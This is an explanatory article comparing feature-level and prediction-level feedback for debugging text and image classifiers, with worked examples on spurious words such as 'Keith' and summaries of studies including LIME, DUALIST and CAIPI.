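# Debugging machine-learning models by correcting their features rather than their individual predictions

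## Correcting a prediction and correcting a feature

Model debugging means finding and repairing faults in a trained machine-learning model. Many of these faults come from the training data rather than the program code. The model learns to rely on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training examples, and it keeps relying on that pattern where the two are no longer linked. A person who notices this can correct individual predictions and train the model further on the corrections, which is prediction-level feedback, or find the pattern and change how much it counts in every prediction, which is feature-level feedback. Researchers have tried both since the 2000s, first with programs that sorted e-mail and newsgroup posts, and later with image classifiers and language models.

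### Classifiers and their features

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes: an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam", a film review to "positive" or "negative". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, begin with logistic regression, and the worked example below needs nothing more complicated. The text first becomes a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. These are its input features, measurable properties of the raw text; a common choice is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not. Every feature has a weight, positive if the feature is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and gets a score:

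z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives exactly 0.5, the usual decision boundary, so the sign of the score determines the predicted class.

Training sets the weights by comparing the predicted probability for each labeled text with its label (1 or 0) and adjusting the weights slightly to narrow the gap. In logistic regression, the weight of each word present in the text changes by the step size times the gap, so larger errors cause larger changes. The weights of words absent from the text stay the same.

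In older systems people designed the features by hand, but neural networks learn their own. A network for classifying text usually has a first part that turns the text into a list of internal numbers and a last layer that weights those numbers, much as logistic regression weights words. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, call each number a feature and assume that it captures some pattern or quality of the input that helps with the task. Because nobody chose or named these learned features, a person who wants to correct one first has to work out what it responds to.

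### Spurious features, bugs and test scores

A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. In a widely used example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of messages from internet discussion groups. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but when they examined single predictions, they found that it relied on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted a lot. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found the same with neural networks. "Keith", "Gregg"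 and "Schneider" were prominent among the words their models used as signs of atheism.

The 94% figure was correct, but it was a poor guide to how the model would perform on other data. The held-out posts came from the same groups as the training posts, with the same headers and regular posters, so the false evidence worked there too. It would not work on web pages about religion. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Spurious features are one reason a model that scores well before a shift scores badly after it.

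Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) point out in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* that repeatedly checking a hand-edited model against the same held-out data can lead to overfitting, in which the model gets better on those texts but no better, or worse, on others. They therefore divide their data into a training set to fit the model, a development set to provide feedback while a person is changing it, and a test set that is used only at the end. Relying on the name "Keith" will still raise a model's score on an untouched test set if that set comes from the same source as the rest, so exposing that sort of fault requires data from elsewhere.

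Papers in this field often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of the items a model put in a class that belong there, and recall is the share of the items belonging there that the model found. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.55. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

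A model with a spurious feature may run exactly as its programmers intended and still have a bug. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a model bug as contamination in the learning or prediction process that causes wrong predictions or makes the model learn associations that lead to error. The contamination may be in the training data, in the model's parameters (weights accidentally reset, for instance) or in the inputs it receives once in use. The newsgroup classifier therefore has a bug even on the posts it files correctly, if it files them because of "Posting". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) adopt the same definition in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing models. They add that some researchers use "debugging" to mean only finding the cause of an error, while others require a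 repair. Feedback matters only in the second sense, where someone goes on to change the model.

### Explanations of one prediction and of a whole model

A person has to see the evidence a model uses before correcting it. A local explanation covers a single prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, produces one by deleting random words from a text and recording how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a small linear model to the results, counting the variants closest to the original text most heavily. The small model's weights show which words pushed the prediction in which direction. A global explanation describes the model apart from any particular input. For a logistic regression over a few dozen words, the list of weights is a global explanation. For a neural network, someone has to construct a summary, such as a picture of the phrases that most strongly activate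 each learned feature.

Local explanations take a lot of reading because people have to go through them one example at a time. Global explanations have to leave things out, so they may miss rare faults. Of the fifteen debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tabulate, ten showed people only local explanations, and just one asked for feedback on learned features.

People who see the false evidence may not act on it, either. Adebayo and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo forest. The model then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had almost certainly learned to use the background. Heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions also highlighted the background. In the accompanying study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers,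 and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. When a model relied on spurious backgrounds, most participants noted that the heat map missed the part of the picture they had expected it to highlight. The median rating was still 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some participants recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

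### What a person corrects, and how much the person sees

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) lists three ways to give a model feedback besides labels: removing input features and retraining, adding people's annotations of explanations to the training objective, and disabling features inside the model's internal representation. The options apply to the newsgroup classifier as follows.

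| What the person corrects | Example | What the correction acts on |
|---|---|---|
| A label | "This post is Christian, not atheist." | One training example |
| A word in one explanation | "'Keith' should not have counted in this post." | The reasons for one prediction, by way of extra training data or a changed training objective |
| A word everywhere | Set the weight of "Keith" to zero. | Every text that contains the word |
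| A learned feature | Switch off the internal feature that responds to posters' names. | Every text that activates it, including texts with names that nobody listed |

Corrections to labels and to single explanations are prediction-level feedback. Corrections to a word everywhere or to a learned feature are feature-level feedback.

How much of the model a person sees when making a correction is separate from whether they correct a prediction or a feature. Wu and colleagues use the term local decisions for choices that people make without access to all the available information, or without considering it. Such a decision can affect the entire model. In their experiments, each participant looked at one word, a pair of performance scores and ten snippets of text, and then kept the word or removed it from the classifier. The choice applied to every document, even though the participant had seen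 so little, and on average the changes did not improve the models. Prediction-level feedback, in turn, can come from a decision that is not local. For example, someone might study the full list of weights and the errors in every class, conclude that the training data contain too few Christian posts by people called Keith, and label twenty more.

The local decision pitfall occurs when choices that each look like improvements fail to improve the whole model or make it worse. Later work describes it as over-generalising from a single observation. *Orbit* (2024), a framework for designing ranking systems with several objectives, tries to prevent it by showing people individual examples and aggregate results together. This changes what people see but does not determine what they correct. The literature often changes both at once. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, for example, distinguish their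 method from earlier ones by saying that it collects feedback on learned features in light of the big picture of the model. If such a method outperforms earlier ones, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the improvement comes from correcting features or from seeing more of the model.

### A worked example: the weight of "Keith"

Suppose a logistic regression with three input features and no bias predicts the probability that a text is atheist rather than Christian. "Keith" has a weight of +3, because a prolific atheist poster in the training data has that name, and "church" and "prayer" have weights of −1 each. A Christian writes a text that mentions Keith and a church. The score is 3 − 1 = +2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of atheism of 0.88, so the model misclassifies the text.

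One way to fix the error is to supply the right label and train on this text alone, with a step size of 0.1. On the first pass, the gap between prediction and label is 0.88, so the weights of "Keith" and "church" each fall by 0.088 and the score falls by 0.176. The steps get smaller as the prediction improves. After fourteen passes the score is still slightly above zero, and the fifteenth makes it negative. The alternative is to set the weight of "Keith" to zero.

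| | Before | After 15 steps on the first text | After setting "Keith" to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "Keith" | +3 | +1.95 | 0 |
| Weight of "church" | −1 | −2.05 | −1 |
| Weight of "prayer" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Christian text with "Keith" and "church" | +2 (0.88), wrong | −0.10 (0.48), right | −1 (0.27), right |
| Christian text with "Keith" and "prayer" | +2 (0.88), wrong | +0.95 (0.72), wrong | −1 (0.27), right |

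The label showed that the answer was wrong but not why, so the training procedure changed the weights of both words equally, even though the weight of "church" already favored the right answer. The prediction for the text about Keith and prayer improved, because that text shares a weight with the corrected one, but it was still wrong. Fixing it by training on the first text alone would take more than fifty repeats, and by then the weight of "church" would be about −3.

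In practice, the corrected text joins the rest of the training set, where all the atheist posts containing "Keith" push the word's weight back up. Enough Christian texts that contain "Keith" but otherwise vary in vocabulary would lower the weight and keep it low. So correcting predictions can achieve the same result as correcting the feature, provided that someone finds or writes those texts.

Setting the weight to zero helps only if the person doing it has judged the feature correctly. If the classifier's job is to sort more posts from the same newsgroup, "Keith" may be excellent evidence. A post by Keith complaining about a church scored +2 before the change, which was correct, and scores −1 after it, which is wrong. The change affects every post of that kind, just as it fixed all the errors in the table at once. It isn't always easy to tell whether a feature is useful by looking at it.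 Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had none. Removing that word as an obvious mistake would discard real evidence from every review that contains it.

### The argument for correcting features

The *FIND* paper largely shaped the current case for feature-level feedback, which rests on three empirical claims. Any of them could be false for a particular model.

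Correcting a feature affects every example that depends on it. In the "Keith" classifier, this follows from the arithmetic. It is less certain in a neural network, where several learned features may carry the same information, so switching off one can leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. The wide reach of a correction is also useful only when people judge features correctly more often than not.

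Correcting features is also supposed to reach faults that no inspected example reveals. Feedback on predictions normally begins with an error that somebody has noticed. If the development set contains no Christian who mentions Keith, every prediction that relies on the name will be right, and reading through the errors won't reveal the fault. It is immediately visible in the list of weights, where "Keith" is at the top. How well this works for larger models depends on how much their global explanations show. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni concede that *FIND*, which relies on global explanations alone, worked better on conspicuous faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as a shift from one type of product review to another.

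The remaining claim is that correcting features spares people a series of case-by-case fixes that may undo one another. Suppose the invented classifier has a fourth word, "science", with a weight of +1.5. An atheist text that mentions science and a church initially scores +0.5, which is right. After the fifteen steps that corrected the prediction for the Christian text about Keith and a church, the atheist text scores −0.55, which is wrong. When someone corrects that error, the weight of "church" will rise again, and the Christian text may again be misclassified.

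Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues for this danger and describe it as a problem of improving individual predictions. But the participants in Wu and colleagues' study were already correcting features, since each decision kept a word in the whole model or removed it. Their choices affected more than a single example and still did not add up to a better model. Someone who switches off learned features one by one, after a brief look at each, could go wrong in the same way.

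## Labelling words instead of documents

People can give feature-level feedback before a model has any faults to repair. Someone training a program to separate hockey posts from baseball posts can label posts one by one, or tell the program that "puck" indicates hockey and "inning" indicates baseball. Researchers can time both kinds of labelling, which allows an unusually direct comparison of prediction-level and feature-level feedback.

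### What perfect word choices would be worth

Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection* (2005), measured how much better a classifier does when it uses only the most informative words. They started from active learning, in which the program selects the documents that a person labels. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does. After each new label, the program retrained the classifier and selected the document nearest the decision boundary, where the prediction was least certain, to be labelled next. In nearly all of the 42 problems they tested, the classifier had to pick out one topic from a large collection of news stories or newsgroup posts.

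For comparison, they built an "oracle", a program with access to every document's label. It ranked words and short phrases by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a word occurs in a text reduces uncertainty about the text's class. The classifier then learned from the same number of labelled documents as before, but used only the top-ranked words and phrases.

| Average F1 | 7 documents, all words | 7 documents, oracle's words | 22 documents, all words | 22 documents, oracle's words | 1,000 documents, all words |
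|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (10 topics) | 0.345 | 0.446 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.727 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 groups) | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 0.290 | 0.446 |
| TDT broadcast and wire news (10 topics) | 0.186 | 0.290 | 0.282 | 0.407 | 0.751 |

With seven labelled documents, using the oracle's words tripled the average F1 on the newsgroups. With 22, the gain was roughly half as large on the newsgroups and Reuters, but slightly larger on TDT than it had been with seven. These figures are upper limits, because Raghavan and colleagues used whichever number of words gave the best score on each problem. They also tried selecting words automatically from the labelled documents alone, which helped very little or not at all. Seven documents are too few to show which of tens of thousands of words and phrases matter, so that information has to come from another source.

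### How well people choose words, and how fast

Six graduate students and two company employees then took the oracle's place on five of the problems. They saw one word or phrase at a time, with no surrounding text, and marked it as relevant or as "not relevant/don't know". The list mixed the oracle's top 20 with words from much further down its ranking. On average, participants found 65% of the top 20, and 58% of the words they marked as relevant were in the top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%.

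People took 2.8 seconds on average to label a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document, about five times as long. But they found words slightly harder, rating them 3.8 for ease and documents 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 meant very easy. People who knew little about a topic found its words very hard to judge. Several said that context would have helped.

Raghavan and colleagues tested whether such imperfect choices were good enough by replaying the recorded judgments during training. Whenever the program queried a word that a participant had marked as relevant, it multiplied that word's value by ten in every document. Training a support vector machine penalises large weights, and a feature with values ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same influence, so the classifier relied more on the marked words. The program left the other words unchanged instead of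 setting them to zero, because people overlook useful words.

| F1 | 7 documents | 7 documents and word labels | 22 documents | 22 documents and word labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

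The word labels raised F1 on all five problems, at both sizes. But people gave them in addition to the document labels, so labelling would have taken longer. A rougher but fairer comparison is between seven documents with word labels and 22 without. At the speeds above, labelling the fifteen extra documents takes about three and a half minutes, enough to judge some 76 words. The extra documents gave the better classifier on four of the five problems. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, where word labels did much better. After 22 documents the classifier could still hardly recognise the topic, while people who knew what it was about could pick out its vocabulary at once. Their words even worked better than the oracle's, which gave an F1 of 0.46 with seven documents.

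### Turning a word label into a parameter

Multiplying a word's value by ten is a crude way to use a word label. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) gives the label a clearer meaning in DUALIST. This program shows users documents to label next to a column of candidate words for each class. Users click the words that belong to the class and can also type in their own.

DUALIST uses naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates how often each word occurs in each class. To classify a text, it multiplies the estimates for all the words in the text, does this for every class, weights each result by how common the class is, and compares the results. It is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another. The estimate for one word in one class is

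P(word | class) = (m + n) / (sum of m + n over all words in the vocabulary)

where n is the number of times the word occurs in the labelled documents of that class. The other term, m, is a prior count, which works as though the word had already occurred m times before anyone labelled a document. Normally m is 1 for every word, so that a word missing from the labelled documents doesn't get a probability of zero. If a user assigns the word to the class, m becomes 1 + α. Settles set α to 50 after finding that accuracy hardly changed for values below 100.

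Suppose a classifier has a vocabulary of 1,000 words, two equally common classes, hockey and baseball, and no labelled documents. Every word has a prior count of 1 in each class, so the probability of "puck" is 1/1,000 in both, and a text containing only that word has a 0.5 probability of being about hockey. If a user assigns "puck" to hockey, its count in that class rises from 1 to 51 and the class total rises from 1,000 to 1,050, which makes its probability 51/1,050, or 0.0486. Its probability in baseball is still 0.001, so the word is now about 49 times as likely in a hockey text as in a baseball text, and the probability that the one-word text is about hockey rises to 0.98.

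The label also slightly affects unlabelled words. It raises the hockey total, so the probability of each unlabelled word in that class falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,050, which makes the word slight evidence for baseball. Labelling words for only one class therefore changes how the classifier treats texts that contain none of those words.

DUALIST then uses the labelled words to estimate how likely each unlabelled document is to belong to each class. It adds these documents to the counts at a tenth of the weight of a labelled document and recalculates the word probabilities. If posts containing "puck" often contain "goalie", "goalie" becomes evidence for hockey even though no one labelled it. With ten oracle-chosen words per class and no labelled documents, this procedure reached 96.9% accuracy on baseball against hockey, 70.7% on all 20 newsgroups and 72.0% on positive and negative film reviews.

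A different method, generalized expectation, treats a word label as a target for the model's predictions. The target might be that 95% of documents containing "inning" should be classified as baseball. Training then includes a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on unlabelled documents move away from that figure. With ten words per class, this method reached only 49.7% accuracy on the 20 newsgroups and took more than five minutes to train, compared with seven seconds for DUALIST. But Settles found that with more than 30 words per class, generalized expectation was often more accurate than DUALIST.

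### Words and documents in the same number of minutes

In *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (2009), Druck, Settles and McCallum let a program choose which features to ask about. They worked on sequence labelling, in which a model labels each part of a text instead of the whole. A user might, for example, label the word "call" as usually signalling contact details. In simulations and with real users, labelling the features the program chose produced better models than labelling whole examples, even when active learning had chosen the examples. It also produced better models than labelling features not chosen this way.

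Settles tested DUALIST, a program that asks users to label both words and documents, with five members of his research group. Each had six minutes to train a classifier on each of three collections (university web pages, science newsgroups and film reviews). They did this once with the full program and twice labelling only documents, which were chosen by active learning one time and at random the other. The full program gave clearly better results in 13 of the 15 trials, and its classifiers often reached at least 90% of the accuracy of one trained on all the labels. This suggests that labelling both words and documents works better than labelling documents alone, but the study didn't test labelling words alone.

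Labelling a suggested word took 3.2 seconds on average, typing in a new one 5.9 and labelling a document 10.8. Participants spent most of the first three minutes on words and then turned increasingly to documents, probably because they had used up the obvious words. In a separate simulation with an oracle, adding 90 words to an initial ten improved accuracy much more than adding 100 documents on three of four collections. At the participants' speeds, the words would take about five minutes and the documents eighteen. On the fourth collection, Reuters, the extra words reduced accuracy. The oracle had to supply all 90, so when it ran out of better words it labelled "south" as a sign of company acquisitions and "proven" as a sign of gold.

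In both trials where DUALIST brought no clear advantage, the participant labelled words in an unusual way. One, working on the film reviews, typed in only four words and never answered the program's queries about words. The other, working on the university pages, gave 71% of his word labels to one class, course pages. Some of these words, such as "instructor", also fitted pages about academic staff, and the classifier became biased towards courses.

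Because five computer scientists may know better than most people what helps a classifier, Settles and Zhu repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers* (2012) with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After excluding spammers and people with technical problems, they had 73 participants for the science newsgroups and 98 for the film reviews. On the newsgroups, users of the full program trained significantly better classifiers than people who labelled only documents. On the film reviews, where participants had ten minutes, there was no significant difference, and the full program seemed to lag slightly behind active learning with documents. Judging sentiment from single words may be harder than judging topics. Wu and colleagues, who also worked with sentiment, found that selecting words did not help on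 average.

Among participants who used the full program, those who typed in words of their own did better than those who only answered questions. On the film reviews, each extra word typed in was associated with an increase of 0.2 percentage points in final accuracy, while the number of suggested words a person labelled made no measurable difference. On the newsgroups, an even spread of word labels across the classes seemed to matter more, though the evidence was weaker. Participants chose whether to type in words, so those who did may have understood the task better to begin with.

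### Labels from people with no training in machine learning

*End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) gave users more freedom. Its 43 participants were mostly students and had no background in machine learning; the researchers excluded computer science students. Each participant had twelve minutes to read 24 newsgroup messages, already sorted into computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space, and to highlight anything that would help a program sort future messages. They could mark punctuation, phrases such as "space shuttle", or separate words that belonged together, such as "cold" and "flu". They marked an average of 32 features each, and 40% of these were not in the classifier's vocabulary. A longer paper with the same title (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested more algorithms on the same participants' labels.

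Under ideal conditions, adding ten oracle labels per class through DUALIST's prior counts raised the macro F1 of naive Bayes from 0.64 to 0.82 with the same 24 labelled messages. The participants' labels helped less, and some algorithms scored about ten percentage points lower with them than with a similar number of oracle labels. Still, every algorithm that learned only from the 24 messages and the participants' labels did better with the full set of those labels than without them, and the prior counts worked best.

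The failures came from algorithms that also used unlabelled documents, where one bad word label can affect thousands of documents. One of these was a support vector machine that used the word labels to assign provisional classes to unlabelled messages and then trained on the result. With the participants' labels, it did worse than an ordinary support vector machine with no word labels. Generalized expectation, which had reached 0.82 with the oracle's labels, had the lowest score of the semi-supervised methods. The word labels were its only source of supervision in this set-up, so nothing could offset a bad one.

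Unlabelled documents could hurt performance even when the word labels came from the oracle. On one set of Reuters stories, Das and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.67 for plain naive Bayes and 0.78 with prior counts for the labelled words. Adding the unlabelled stories lowered the second figure to 0.43. Plain naive Bayes with the unlabelled stories but no word labels scored 0.40, so the problem was how the algorithm used those stories, and good word labels could not compensate for it.

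The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant picked. The word has nothing to do with medicine. It seems to come from the line introducing a quoted message, and it may be as poor a guide to other medical texts as "Posting" was to atheism. Leaving it out still counted as a mistake by information gain, and the participants' features scored less than half as high on average as the oracle's. Because the test messages came from the same collection, the scores may underrate people who refuse to use such words.

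### Why the advantage shrinks

Word labels matter most at the beginning because, in DUALIST's formula, the prior count for a labelled word stays at 51 while the counts from labelled documents keep growing. Suppose that "puck" makes up 1% of the words in hockey posts and never occurs in baseball posts, that every post is 100 words long, and that the vocabulary still has 1,000 words. The middle columns below give the probability of hockey for a text consisting only of "puck", without DUALIST's extra step for unlabelled documents. The last column gives the same probability for "score", which makes up 0.1% of the words in both kinds of post and which a user has wrongly assigned to hockey. The correct probability for "score" is 0.5.

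| Labelled posts per class | "Puck", no word label | "Puck", labelled hockey | "Score", wrongly labelled hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

With ten posts per class, the classifier learns most of what the label for "puck" provided, and after a hundred the label adds almost nothing. The mistake about "score" lasts much longer, because the word is rarer and the posts have to outweigh an incorrect label. A mix of correct and incorrect word labels can therefore help at first and do harm later. Real classifiers have to learn many words, most of them less common than "puck", so the benefit should fade more slowly than in this example.

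With more labelled documents, a model can also learn from more words, so concentrating on a few helps less. In a longer version of their report, Raghavan and colleagues give the number of features that worked best for each problem. For the 20 newsgroups, the average rose from 48 with seven labelled documents to 487 with 22, but almost all of the increase came from the group for items on sale, where the number rose from 33 to 8,608. In the other nineteen groups, the average rose only from about 50 to 60, and on the TDT news stories it fell slightly. The shrinking gains in F1 are therefore better evidence than these counts that word labels lose value as documents are added.

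All of this assumes that the labelled documents resemble the texts people will use the classifier on. If the labelled documents share a spurious feature, adding more of them makes the problem worse. Suppose that "Keith" makes up 1% of the words in a thousand atheist posts and never occurs in a thousand Christian ones, with the same post length and vocabulary as before. A user who knows that the name is misleading assigns it to the Christian class to cancel its effect. The prior count of 51 is far too small for that, and the classifier still gives a text consisting only of "Keith" a 0.95 probability of being atheist. Prior counts are suited to a classifier with very little training data. If a classifier has already learned a spurious feature from plenty of data, it needs a correction that the data cannot outweigh, such as removing the word altogether.

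## Correcting the explanation of one prediction at a time

People who label words in advance have to think of the words themselves, and someone training a classifier to sort posts about religion would not think to tell it to ignore "Posting" or "Keith". The main alternative to feature-level feedback therefore starts with a trained model and one of its predictions. A program lists the parts of the input that led to the prediction, and a person marks the ones that should not have counted.

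Correcting an explanation identifies the word at fault, which a label does not. It also helps when the model makes the right prediction for the wrong reason, since the label alone would not reveal the fault. And the person judges a concrete text, which is easier than judging an unnamed learned feature.

### How LIME scores the words of one text

LIME needs only a classifier's outputs, so it works on models of any type. The linear model g that it fits to shortened copies of a text x gives each word a score and adds up the scores of the words still present. If f(z) is the probability that the classifier gives for a copy z, the fit minimises

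Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. A cap on the number of words with a non-zero score keeps the explanation short.

In the earlier classifier, "Keith" has a weight of +3 and "church" a weight of −1. A text of just these two words has four versions. Suppose each deleted word halves a version's weight in the fit.

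| Words left in the text | Probability of atheism | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Keith, church | 0.88 | 1 |
| Keith | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| church | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best fit gives "Keith" a score of +0.56 and "church" a score of −0.12, so a reader can see that the prediction depended mainly on the name. These scores describe how the probability changes for texts close to this one. With the same classifier, "Keith" and "church" would have different scores in a text with several more religious words.

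Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any text, and it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. They also note that LIME explains image classifications by scoring patches of the picture, and the presence or absence of patches can't explain why a model classifies every sepia-toned photograph as "retro". LIME's random sampling is another problem. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations, so a person may end up correcting noise in the explanation rather than a fault in the model.

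### Deleting the marked words from the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test how a newsgroup classifier would perform on other texts. They compared a support vector machine trained on the original posts with one trained on the same posts after they had manually removed many features that would not generalise.

| Accuracy | Newsgroup posts | Web pages |
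|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The classifier that was more accurate on the newsgroup posts did worse on the web pages. After seeing both classifiers' explanations side by side for only six posts, most crowdworkers picked the one that did better on the web pages.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts with the ten most important words in each, and marked words for deletion. The researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier for each person. Five new people then repeated the process on each of the ten classifiers, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. Although the participants had no expertise in machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed, average accuracy on those pages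 rose with each round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under eleven minutes of participants' time per final classifier.

This is strong evidence that people can use explanations of single predictions to repair a model. It is weaker evidence for prediction-level feedback, because when participants marked a word while reading one post, they removed that word from every post and so corrected a feature.

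The participants were also not very selective. Three rounds of ten posts with ten words each show at most 300 different words, and participants in the more successful version of the experiment deleted an average of 200, at least two thirds of what they saw. Deleting so many words worked on a classifier that relied heavily on headers and names, but it could have made the classifier much worse if most of the listed words had been real evidence.

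The choice of posts also made a difference. Participants read individual explanations, but in the more successful version a program used an overview of the data to select them. It first explained every candidate post and calculated each word's overall importance, the square root of the sum of its scores across all the explanations. It then chose posts one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most importance in words not yet shown. With randomly chosen posts, participants deleted only 157 words on average, and the classifiers improved less.

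### Turning a correction into training examples

CAIPI keeps the correction closer to the example that prompted it. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combined LIME with active learning. They published the method the following year in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). It works as follows:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example, usually one for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain.
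2. The classifier predicts the label.
3. LIME lists the components, such as words or pixels, that contributed most to the prediction.
4. A person checks the result. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the components that should not have counted.
5. For each marked component, the program makes a fixed number of copies of the example, changing that component and keeping the label. These copies are called counterexamples.
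6. The program adds the example and its counterexamples to the training set, retrains the classifier and starts again.

Ordinary active learning cannot handle a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons. The counterexamples handle it by breaking the link between the component and the label. Suppose two copies differ only in one irrelevant feature, which is 2 in one copy and 5 in the other. If a linear classifier must give both copies the same score, the feature's weight w must satisfy 2w = 5w, so w must be zero. Teso and Kersting make this argument for support vector machines, where it holds exactly only for counterexamples on the margin, the minimum distance from the decision boundary that training tries to enforce.

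The argument works less well for a word that is deleted. Suppose an atheist text contains "Keith", "church" and "science", and "science" has a weight of +1.5. The score is +3.5, so the prediction is right, but a person marks "Keith" as irrelevant. A copy without the name scores +0.5. Training on that copy raises the weights of "science" and "church" equally and leaves the weight of "Keith" unchanged, because the copy does not contain that word. The weight of "Keith" falls only if the classifier is retrained with a penalty on large weights and the weight of "science" rises to replace part of it. For their own experiment with text, Teso and Kersting used a different type of counterexample, adapted from earlier work on annotators' reasons.

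Their clearest success was on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 clothing images in ten classes. They added a small square to a corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the class, and in the test images it was random. A neural network trained on these images reached 48% accuracy on the test set. Accuracy rose to 82% when they added, for every training image, one counterexample in which the square had a random shade.

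In another experiment, the images were grids of 5 by 5 colored pixels, and two rules described the positive class. One was that the four corners had the same color, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. Every image satisfied both rules or neither, so even unlimited labels would not have shown which rule was intended. Corrections based on the intended rule moved one type of support vector machine clearly towards it. They had little effect on another type, which tends to spread its weight over many features and could go on using both rules. A correction therefore works only if the model can represent the intended rule without the unwanted one.

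In both experiments a program supplied the corrections, marking every irrelevant component and no relevant ones. In the clothing experiment it also corrected every training image, which nobody would do by hand. In a third experiment, on atheist and Christian newsgroup posts, simulated corrections made the explanations agree better with a list of relevant words. But an automatic feature-selection method produced that list, and such methods can select artefacts, as when the oracle selected "writes" as a medical word.

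The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched three training sessions of a classifier and only rated it. The images and predictions were the same in each session, but the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the classifier had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations gradually came to match the rule and 12% when they did not. So the students used the explanations to judge the model, but the experiment did not test whether they could correct it.

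### Penalising the wrong reasons during training

A correction can also change the training objective directly, without any new examples. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this with input gradients, which measure how much a model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Their loss, the quantity that training minimises, is

loss = Σₙ −log pₙ(right class) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σ_k log pₙk]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

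The first term rewards correct predictions. In the second term, pₙk is the probability the model gives to class k for example n, and xₙd is the value of feature d in that example. Aₙd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to marked features. The last term penalises large parameters θ, as ordinary training often does. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

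In a two-class logistic regression, the expression in square brackets is the feature's weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. In the text about Keith and a church, the weight is 3 and p is 0.88, so marking "Keith" adds a penalty of about 5.2 times λ₁. Setting the weight to zero removes the penalty. Because the weight is the same in every text, marking "Keith" in one text can reduce its influence in all of them.

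A neural network's output may barely respond to a feature in the marked examples and still respond strongly to it in others. To change the network's general behaviour, people may need to mark the feature in many different examples, or use a rule that marks it automatically. Such a rule is easy to write if the feature is always in the same place, but much harder if it is a misleading background that can appear anywhere in a photograph.

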